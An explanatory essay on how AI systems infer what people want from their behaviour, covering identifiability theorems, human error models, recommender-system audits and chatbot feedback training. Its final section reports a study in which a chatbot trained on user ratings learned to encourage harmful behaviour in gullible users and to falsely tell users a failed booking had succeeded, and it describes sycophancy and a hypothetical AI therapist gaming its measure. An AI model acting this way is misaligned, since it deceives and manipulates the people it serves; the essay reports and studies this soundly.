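In words, whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret. Suppose that whichever of videos and sleep Nadia prefers is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth −1. An assistant that always steers her to the wrong one leaves her 2 worse off each evening than the right one would, which is the worst possible regret. If it can't tell which she prefers, it can toss a coin, for an average regret of 1. Any other policy would have a higher average regret under one of her two possible preferences. This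 is a bound on the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a typical assistant would do so badly.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an AI system can't work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest theory that fits their behavior, as scientists often do when several theories fit their data. Each theory pairs a reward function, which represents what the person wants, with a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The paper measures a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and describes three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions. A planner that ignores what the person wants is a strange theory of that person, but it can still fit their behavior.

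| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She doesn't want anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants to do |

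An assistant that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to help Nadia with anything. If it accepted the greedy pair, it would never think she needed correcting. If it accepted the anti-greedy pair, it would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do.

These pairs are all very simple. Any pair that fits Nadia's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a program for her policy. Each degenerate pair is that program plus a few extra lines. A sensible pair would also have to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full theory would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in a particular person.

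They argue that sensible pairs are more complex than degenerate ones but don't prove it. They do prove that every sensible pair has a mirror image, with the signs of both the planner and the reward function reversed, which predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple. If the sensible theory is that Nadia wants sleep but gives in to temptation, the mirror image is that she wants to avoid sleep and is systematically bad at avoiding it. So a preference for simple theories can't rule out that she wants the opposite of what we think.

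These results assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair was the shortest, but only if they already knew which pair was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of complexity that include a program's running time, and find that the problem remains.

### The easy goal inference problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by considering what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. It is "easy" because a real system would have far less to work with, but Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

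He argues that if we only want an AI system to do a task as well as a person does, it can imitate her. Inferring her goals is useful when we want the system to do better than she would. It must then depart from her behaviour in some places, and the model of her errors determines which ones. "The error model isn't an afterthought," he writes, "it's the main affair." In Nadia's case, the assistant's decision depended entirely on the 2 units for immediacy.

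Developers also cannot train an error model in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because a system with the complete table already predicts perfectly. The inversion problem that Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate with their smart pantry has the same source. Cognitive science might not supply the answer either. Christiano suspects that the best principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which few people would want an assistant to promote for them.

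He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks. A driver going to the shops is trying to get there safely and reasonably fast, so treating the wobbles in her steering as noise does little harm. He doubts that such models will work for designing a city or running a company, where it is much less clear what counts as a mistake.

An error model also affects whether a system classifies its own influence as help or manipulation. An advertisement that leads people to buy something may have informed them about a product they like or overridden their judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations can fit the same purchases. They add that if a person is not fully rational, a system that maximises her inferred reward gets more of it by taking decisions away from her. They also note that their formalism doesn't yet include a notion of self-determination that would count against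 this.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much harm an imperfect one does. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, describe Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task such as writing a paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days of procrastination, a model that assumed she was rational apart from some noise implied with great confidence that she didn't care about the paper. When they used a model that allowed for the possibility that she gave extra weight to the present, it never implied this with confidence.

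A system can also be wrong about what a person knows or notices. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because he doesn't notice the cheaper packet, which contains more. A robot that assumes he considered both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, such errors often made no difference to what the robot did, but in the worst cases the robot learned the opposite of the true reward function.

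In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared many biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. They simulated people with each bias and had a program infer their reward functions. With real people, they would have had to work out the true reward functions themselves, and might not have noticed if their assumptions were wrong.

When the program treated a systematically biased person's mistakes as random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guesses. But in many cases it did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It also did better when it modelled a short-sighted person as short-sighted in slightly the wrong way than when it treated her mistakes as random.

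Biased people's preferences were sometimes easier to infer than those of rational people. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. Their behaviour provided about half of the information needed to identify their preferences. This is only an advantage if the program inferring the preferences takes the drivers' short-sightedness into account.

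In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in a model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose inferred reward function has a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour only around the exact actions that the system happens to observe.

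They also prove a more encouraging result. Suppose that behaviour responds smoothly to reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × (divergence between true and assumed behaviour),

where *c* is a positive constant that measures the strength of the log-concavity. Under this assumption, better models of people guarantee a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues tested this with 10 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the players' actual behaviour, it inferred the position of the landing pad more accurately.

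This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the right model would identify a unique reward function. Their bound also depends on how far a person's behaviour diverges from what the model would predict for someone with her *true* reward function, rather than on how well it fits her behaviour. The noisy-rationality model fits Nadia's evenings perfectly, but only by assigning her the wrong preference. If her true difference is −0.61, the model would predict that she chooses videos on 35% of evenings, but she chooses them on 80%. This large divergence means the bound allows a large error, but an assistant that saw only her evenings couldn't detect the divergence. The Lunar Lander researchers could measure it because they knew where the landing pad was.

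A system might learn more by experimenting than by only observing. Suppose a man remembers all his good restaurant meals as good, and half of his bad ones too. If 40% of a restaurant's meals are good, he will think 70% are. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that someone who sees only his choices can't distinguish him from an unbiased man whose restaurants really are that good. They also consider confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news about an option more heavily the more they already favour it. Under certain conditions, a system can detect this bias by making the favoured option fail many times in a row, because an unbiased person will give up on it while a biased one will keep choosing it. The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias like the restaurant-goer's.

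Such experiments require a system to give people bad outcomes on purpose, which they may reasonably resent. The experiments are also best suited to detecting errors about facts, such as how good the meals are. An experiment could show that Nadia's choices depend on the time of day, but not whether her morning self or her evening self is mistaken.

### Mistaking means for ends

People also choose many things only for what they lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an assistant that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and chose them for her health.

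They prove that in some environments even a slight confusion between the two produces the worst possible result. Their example has three states, which we can think of as ordinary life, studying and finishing a course. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 0 to a student, a day of study −1 and finishing 100. One day of study is enough to finish, but she then waits an average of 100 days before she can start another course. Her best strategy is to finish each course as soon as possible, which gives her an average of about 0.97 a day.

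Suppose an AI system sees her choosing to study and infers that a day of study is worth 5 to her. By this measure, finishing courses is worth about 1.03 a day and studying forever without finishing is worth 5, so the system would keep her studying forever. Her true average would be −1 a day, the lowest possible, even though the system was right about the value of finishing and its error about the value of studying was small by comparison.

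A common method of learning from human feedback asks people to compare short clips of behaviour and assumes that they judge each clip by the rewards within it. But people also consider where a clip is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps with this in mind, the method learns the long-run value of each situation and treats it as an immediate reward. They cite an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from such a reward function. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

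Marklund and colleagues give a more worrying example, which is hypothetical. Therapists often treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. An AI therapist that learned from professional transcripts might come to treat the short abstentions as the goal. Because cured patients leave, the system would score best by its own measure if it kept asking for one more minute and never cured anyone. A company would probably notice and fix this particular problem, but the researchers expect similar ones to follow.

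They prove their result only for the three-state example. They expect similar problems where people can rarely reach what they value most but can easily repeat an unpleasant step towards it. Much of education, medicine and work is like this. Checking a system's predictions may not reveal the error. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve a goal on day 100. A system that infers she enjoys boring work will still predict her behaviour correctly on 99% of days.

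### How people understand one another

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and often seem to get it right. A friend who knew Nadia would probably have a good idea of whether she wanted help getting to bed. This might seem to refute the theorem, since the friend has only Nadia's words and actions to go on.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too. If people often agree about what someone wants, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These normative assumptions concern what counts as a mistake or a true aim. For example, most of us assume that people don't want to be exhausted, and that a decision someone regrets every morning is probably a mistake.

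This explains how people can agree, but they don't always agree, and they can be wrong when they do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values. So an assistant that adopted human assumptions would be adopting those of particular people at a particular time.

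Language can give a system much more evidence about what people want. But speech is also behavior, so it is part of a person's policy and the theorem applies to it too. Nadia might say, "I wish I'd gone to bed," because she thinks she ought to want sleep, or because her friends all complain about being tired. To treat her words as evidence, the assistant has to assume that people usually mean what they say, at least when they have no reason to pretend. This is also a normative assumption, but it is very plausible and rules out many hypotheses.

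Language models have also learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people want. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalled once worrying that a robot tidying a room would destroy a carefully built house of cards. By the time of her talk, Google's model Gemini could correctly predict, when asked, that the owner would probably want the cards left alone. Her concern had become that developers train systems on a reward learned from feedback, which can differ from what the systems have learned about people's wants, instead of training them to act on that knowledge.

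Dragan thought asking the model directly was promising, but showed that its answers could depend on the wording. She asked whether it should just make people think they were happy if improving their lives was very costly. The model said no when she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when she asked for only a yes or no. A more consistent model would not have this problem, but its answers would still reflect the assumptions in the text it learned from.

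This suggests that a system could learn normative assumptions much as it learns other facts about people. It would learn what they *judge* to be mistakes from the many times they call something a mistake, an addiction or a waste of time. Developers would still need to assume that these judgements are a good guide to what people want, which no amount of text can prove. The theorem shows that some assumption is necessary, but it doesn't show that a good one is hard to find, and this one broad assumption is much easier to accept than a separate assumption about every bias.

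Looking inside a person's head might provide further evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and see that the cards favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing, because she is attracted to him and takes his confidence as a sign that he will win. If we could see that she based her estimate of who would win on the cards rather than on Bob's manner, and that her decision depended on that estimate, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would need to know what each part of her decision process represents, and the variables in her brain aren't labelled as they might be in a computer program.

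### Is there a true preference to find?

Behaviour doesn't reveal a person's true reward function, and she may not even have one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise this objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* against behavioural economists who try to "purify" preferences by working out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. They argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology doesn't explain how such an agent would form its preferences.

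In one experiment, students who already owned a coffee mug and were deciding whether to sell it gave it a median value of $7.12. The median was $3.12 among students who were choosing between the mug and money. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with cash. It seems irrational for ownership to make so much difference, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

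In another study, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Again, the time of day seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but this doesn't show whether choosing the apple or choosing the Mars bar is the mistake. Nadia's morning and evening choices raise the same question.

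If the right choice is whatever a person would choose with perfect reasoning, it may still depend on how the options are displayed. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who is more likely to take a cream cake if the cafeteria displays it prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has unlimited information, a superb memory, great intelligence and complete self-control. It isn't obvious that SuperReasoner would ignore the display, because Joe wasn't making an error in logic when the cake caught his eye.

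They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two companies sell identical electricity and someone picks the more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, we can safely assume that she would rather pay less. But the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, and there is no similar ranking for mugs and money or apples and Mars bars.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On a structural account, a purified preference can be part of a coherent set without any inner agent having reasoned its way to it, so the account avoids that strange psychology. But coherence alone doesn't determine which preference is the purified one. A student who values a mug at $7.12 in one situation and $3.12 in another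 could become coherent by using either value in both.

Hausman instead thinks preferences are only evidence of what is good for people. On his view, an assistant could find out how Nadia feels and performs after a late night, and might conclude that sleep is better for her without deciding which of her choices reveals her true self. Infante and colleagues also criticise Hausman, but in their reply to him, *On the Econ within*, they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

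The objection is therefore most serious for a system that aims at preferences themselves. When Nadia's choices conflict and she has no settled preference, the assistant can't discover one, but it can ask her to form one. She might decide to allow herself videos on Fridays and Saturdays and ask for help going to bed on other nights. The assistant could then follow her decision, but it would still have to determine what to do if she said at midnight on a Tuesday that she had changed her mind.

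## What happens when a system learns from people's choices alone?

Recommender systems, the programs that pick which videos, posts or products to show people, learn mainly from what people click, watch and buy. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out that these signals over-represent fast, emotional reactions, especially where people make many choices. Therefore, much of the evidence on what goes wrong when a system learns from little besides people's choices comes from social media.

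### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan, with Jens Ludwig and Manish Raghavan, argue most directly that a system must model people's minds to serve them well. They define an inversion problem as one in which the goal involves a mental state that the data don't measure, so someone has to infer it from behaviour. One of their examples is a smart pantry that is meant to learn what its owner prefers but records only what he eats. Its makers sell the pantry like any other appliance, so they want him to be pleased with it in the long run and aren't trying to sell him more Doritos.

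Their comparison with sonar shows why more data wouldn't help. Suppose a sound takes two seconds to reach an object and return. The object is 1,500 metres away if sound travels through that water at 1,500 metres a second, but 1,450 metres away if it travels at 1,450. The speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. A thousand more pings would measure the two seconds more precisely but wouldn't reveal the speed. Similarly, another year of empty bags would show how fast the pantry's owner eats Doritos, but not whether he is glad to eat them. Testing the pantry's predictions wouldn't expose the problem either, since the test data also record only what he eats.

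Tiredness, like temptation, can distort the choices a system learns from. Developers usually automate X-ray reading by training an algorithm to predict what a radiologist would say. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so the algorithm learns some of the errors they make when tired along with their expertise. In 2023, Kleinberg and Mullainathan knew of no medical algorithm that corrected for this.

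They suggest that inversion problems may be much more common than problems of pure prediction, and report that they struggled to think of cases where behaviour plainly shows a person's state of mind. This seems exaggerated. The pantry in their own example is right about milk, and even finds new foods that its owner likes. Most choices in the survey by Benjamin and colleagues also matched what people expected would make them happier. But records of choices alone can't show which purchases are like the milk and which are like the Doritos.

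### A platform with good intentions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn the argument into a mathematical model. In the model, the platform wants only to make its users better off, but it can't observe how well off they are, so it tries to lengthen their visits. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count as the user's own.

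Take Nadia, who watches videos when she could be asleep. Four numbers describe her evening:

- *v* is the average value of a video to her reflective self while she still wants to watch.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time, such as sleeping.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that her reflective self wants another.
- *p* is the chance, after each video, that impulse carries her into the next one regardless. The paper calls this "moreishness".

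While her reflective self wants more, Nadia gains *v* − *W* from each video, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. After that, videos are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until impulse lets go. This adds *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, which comes to *p*/(1 − *p*) videos, and each one costs her *W*. So

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

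Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform tries out videos with more and more impulsive pull.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos per session | Net value to Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | +1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | +0.2 |
| 0.8 | 9, if she still came | −1.5 |

In the model, Nadia's reflective self decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if a visit is worthwhile on average. With these numbers, visits stop being worthwhile when *p* passes about 0.71 and a session averages 7.5 videos. In the platform's data, her sessions would grow steadily longer until she suddenly quit.

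The platform can't predict this from session length. Suppose Nadia's sessions grow from 6 videos to 7.5. If the cause is a rise in *p* from 0.5 to 0.71, her net value falls from 1.5 to zero. If instead the new videos hold her real interest for longer, with *q* at about 0.85, her net value rises to 2.25.

Impulse isn't always bad for her. If more gripping videos were also more valuable, with *v* equal to 1.5 + 0.8*p*, she would do best when *p* was 0.5. Her net value would then be 3.5, compared with 2.5 for videos with no impulsive pull. Longer sessions don't always mean more value, even when impulse plays no part. A long series of instructional videos may keep her longer than a short one that answers her question, but serve her less well. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that longer visits are a good guide to value if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally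 valuable.

The model rests on the normative assumption that the reflective self is the real one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

A user who understood how the platform learns could try to steer it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while she works, on a service that earns more the longer she listens. Suppose a calm song leads her to hear 4 tracks, while a livelier one leads her to hear 10. If she always accepts the lively song, the service has no reason to offer the calm one. She would have to reject the lively song more than 60% of the time before the service earned more from calm music. Steering the service is harder if other users' tastes determine what it recommends by default.

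### Audits of Facebook and Twitter

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) examines whether real algorithms learn impulses that people don't endorse. It focuses on favouritism towards one's own group, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions.

In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from strangers' recommendations. The researchers had randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. Some people had 15 minutes to choose and were told this was plenty. Others had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The hurried people were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the unhurried people. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, while one trained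 on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place above.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear favouritism in the choices of either the hurried or the unhurried group. The algorithms trained on those choices still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places when trained on hurried choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm averages over many choices, so it can reveal a tendency too faint to detect in the choices themselves. That may be right, but the men's choices don't support the idea that hurry increases favouritism.

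The researchers then audited Facebook. Over video calls, 662 American users shared their screens while research staff recorded the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed and the apparent race of the people who wrote them. The users rated these people's posts from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that users rated equally, Facebook ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus with Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. The users' own ratings showed little or no favouritism in either country.

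Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable bias, which fits the theory, because people report thinking more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to react to. But the two algorithms differ in other ways, and the researchers asked how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much the user wanted to add them. A difference of about one place in 60 is small for any one post, though it could add up on a site that then had 2.9 billion monthly users.

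In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them. For each of 806 users, they collected the algorithm's top ten tweets and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the tweets and asked the user about each one.

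Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than those in the other list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted to see its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and its political tweets left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted, but the overall result gives little support to the idea that people were drawn into a whole feed they would rather not have seen.

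Milli and colleagues also worked out what people would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same tweets by their answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. On Facebook, by contrast, users' stated preferences were less biased than the algorithm. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate, so people may endorse it even though they don't endorse racial favouritism.

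If so, a system that served people's reflective preferences perfectly could give them a more one-sided view of politics. A better model of their minds wouldn't settle whether that would be bad for them, because the answer depends on what the system should aim for. However, the simulation had only about 20 tweets per user, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. People might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if they saw more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed contained much less hostility and did not become more one-sided.

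### Paying people to log off

Neither audit measured wellbeing. Deactivation trials come closer, because researchers pay people to leave a platform and then ask how they feel. Morewedge and colleagues cite a trial in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported greater wellbeing and afterwards used it 22% less than before. They take the drop as a sign that part of the earlier use was habit, though participants may also have discovered that they liked being without Facebook.

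*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for the first week.

People who took the longer break from Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one meta-analysis improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

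These effects are small and could have several causes. People who leave Facebook avoid its ranking algorithm, but they also stop seeing their friends' news and arguments about the election. Phone data showed that people spent most of the time they saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, on other apps. So the trial mostly compares these platforms with other apps, some of which presumably rank content in a similar way, rather than with time offline.

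Even a small improvement from leaving Facebook is hard to reconcile with the two-selves model. In the model, anyone who uses a platform is better off on average for doing so, because otherwise her reflective self would stay away, so making her leave could not improve her life. Perhaps people not only stay on the app on impulse but also open it on impulse, or they misjudge how a visit will affect them. They may also want something from Facebook that doesn't improve their mood, such as keeping up with the election. The extra $125 may have cheered people up a little too.

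### Actual and ideal preferences

A more direct test is to change an algorithm's target and compare the results. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they would *actually* want to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then trained models to predict both answers from a person's reactions to other articles.

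In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 of the articles, then received a recommendation from the remaining ten. Some got the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, others the one they would ideally most want to read, and others a random one. For example, the actual-preference algorithm was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal, and the ideal-preference algorithm one with personal finance tips. The table shows the results for the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. The ratings are on a seven-point scale.

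| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone eventually read the recommended article, so the ratings include those from people who hadn't chosen it.

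Whether the ideal recommendations were better for people depends partly on what wellbeing is. A hedonist could point out that people enjoyed those articles less. It is also hard to learn much about someone's wellbeing from how she feels straight after reading one article, especially if she thinks she *ought* to feel better off for having read about pensions. People's ideals can also be a poor guide to what they will use. Morewedge and colleagues note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones.

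### Ignorance or incentives?

A simpler explanation for users' regrets is that platforms make money from attention. Khambatta and colleagues themselves warn that companies may resist aiming at ideal preferences because they profit from engagement. If a company already knows that its users regret the evenings they spend on its platform, it doesn't need to learn more about their psychology.

Kleinberg and colleagues reply that good intentions wouldn't be enough. A browser plug-in written to re-rank a feed purely for the user's benefit would still have to favour whatever engaged her most if it could learn only from her activity. Morewedge and colleagues add that algorithms built by non-profit organisations and governments also fall short.

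But we can't tell from their model which explanation is right for a real company. A greedy platform that earned money for every video Nadia watched would raise *p* to about 0.71, and so would a well-meaning platform that mistook long visits for happy ones. They would behave differently only after learning that the extra viewing was bad for her, when the well-meaning platform would undo the change and the greedy one would keep it.

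Social media companies have some of this information because they regularly survey their users. How they use the results is therefore better evidence of their motives than their feeds are. Their interests may also conflict less with their users' than the greedy platform's do with Nadia's. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people were willing to pay about 19% more per month for the ideal recommendations, though a company that makes its money from advertising might still prefer the clicks.

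### Models of the mind, or better questions?

A well-meaning platform could also just ask people what they want. The recommender that Khambatta and colleagues built had no theory of why anyone reads about a paternity scandal. It only predicted how people would answer a question. (Even its "actual" preferences came from a question, so the experiment compared two questions with each other, not a question with a record of clicks.)

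Agan and colleagues propose a similar fix for social media. The platform would collect ratings from a small sample of users, learn which kinds of post people click on more or less than their ratings would suggest, and adjust everyone's rankings accordingly. The platform wouldn't have to know in advance that race was involved, or that people were in a hurry.

Under the two-selves model, it is useful for the platform to ask users how many videos they wanted to watch. If Nadia says that she wanted to watch 5 videos on a typical evening, and she watched 6, then *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 and *p* is 0.5. The platform needs the model to calculate *p*, but not to see that she stayed longer than she wanted. It shouldn't simply minimise this overshoot, though, because someone who never opens the app has no overshoot.

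The platform could also learn from small design changes. For example, it might suggest a break, which gives the reflective self a chance to leave. If many people then stop watching, impulse was probably keeping them there. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on the designer's beliefs about how a break affects people, which can't be learned from the data.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also recommend small surveys, but they think platforms will need formal psychological models too. A platform could give more weight to deliberate behaviour, such as writing a comment, than to clicks. But even the most deliberate behaviour it records may be somewhat biased. To estimate what people would choose with still more thought, the platform would have to make an assumption about how quickly the bias shrinks as people take more care. Morewedge and colleagues add that people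 often can't explain their preferences, so their statements can't fully replace data on their behaviour.

Such a model wouldn't have to be perfect. A pantry that allowed for several possible reasons for eating Doritos could hold off on ordering a bigger bag. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's best success story uses very little psychology. People tend to click on search results near the top of a page even when there are better ones further down. Researchers measured this tendency with eye tracking, and developers used the finding to improve search rankings. This required a model of one kind of error, but not of why people were searching.

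Asking people what they want also assumes that their considered answers count for more than their clicks. A developer can accept this without a theory of why people click. The assumption is most reasonable when people can know the answer. Nadia can say at midnight how long she had meant to watch, but she may not know whether a year of late nights has made her worse at her job. To find out, a platform would need evidence from the whole year, even if it understood her motives well.

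## Do the chatbots people prefer leave them better off?

Chatbot developers depend less on clicks than social media companies do, because they also ask people to rate answers. These stated preferences take more thought than a click on the next video, but people usually give them before acting on an answer. To find out whether people fare as well as their ratings suggest, researchers have followed them for periods ranging from a single conversation to about five weeks.

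### How ratings reward flattery

Suppose Omar asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding. In one answer, the chatbot says he was right to protect his peace of mind. In another, it suggests that he ring her and apologise. If raters choose the first kind of answer even slightly more often, RLHF will train the model to agree with Omar and with people who have behaved much worse. This can happen even if no rater wants flattery in general. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with users or praise them too much.

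In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In tests before the release, users had seemed to like it. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the reward that had limited flattery. But the company had changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed.

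*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of ratings more directly. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They then trained it over several rounds on ratings from other language models, which played the users. Some of these simulated users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs, and gave it a good rating if it encouraged them. Others asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, asked about politics, or wanted to book a flight.

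Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, violence and theft. In the booking conversations, its tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. The users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made the temptation conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and gave harmful encouragement only to them, and appropriate advice to everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

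Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking conversations, though, this stopped the chatbot from lying but led it to talk people out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

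Williams and colleagues chose their simulated users' weaknesses, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that a system can become worse for people as it gets better at predicting them. The chatbot learned which users would reward harmful advice, and training on ratings reinforced exploiting them. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Developers therefore can't treat a system's stated concern for wellbeing as evidence that it is optimising for wellbeing.

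### Advice that people rate highly

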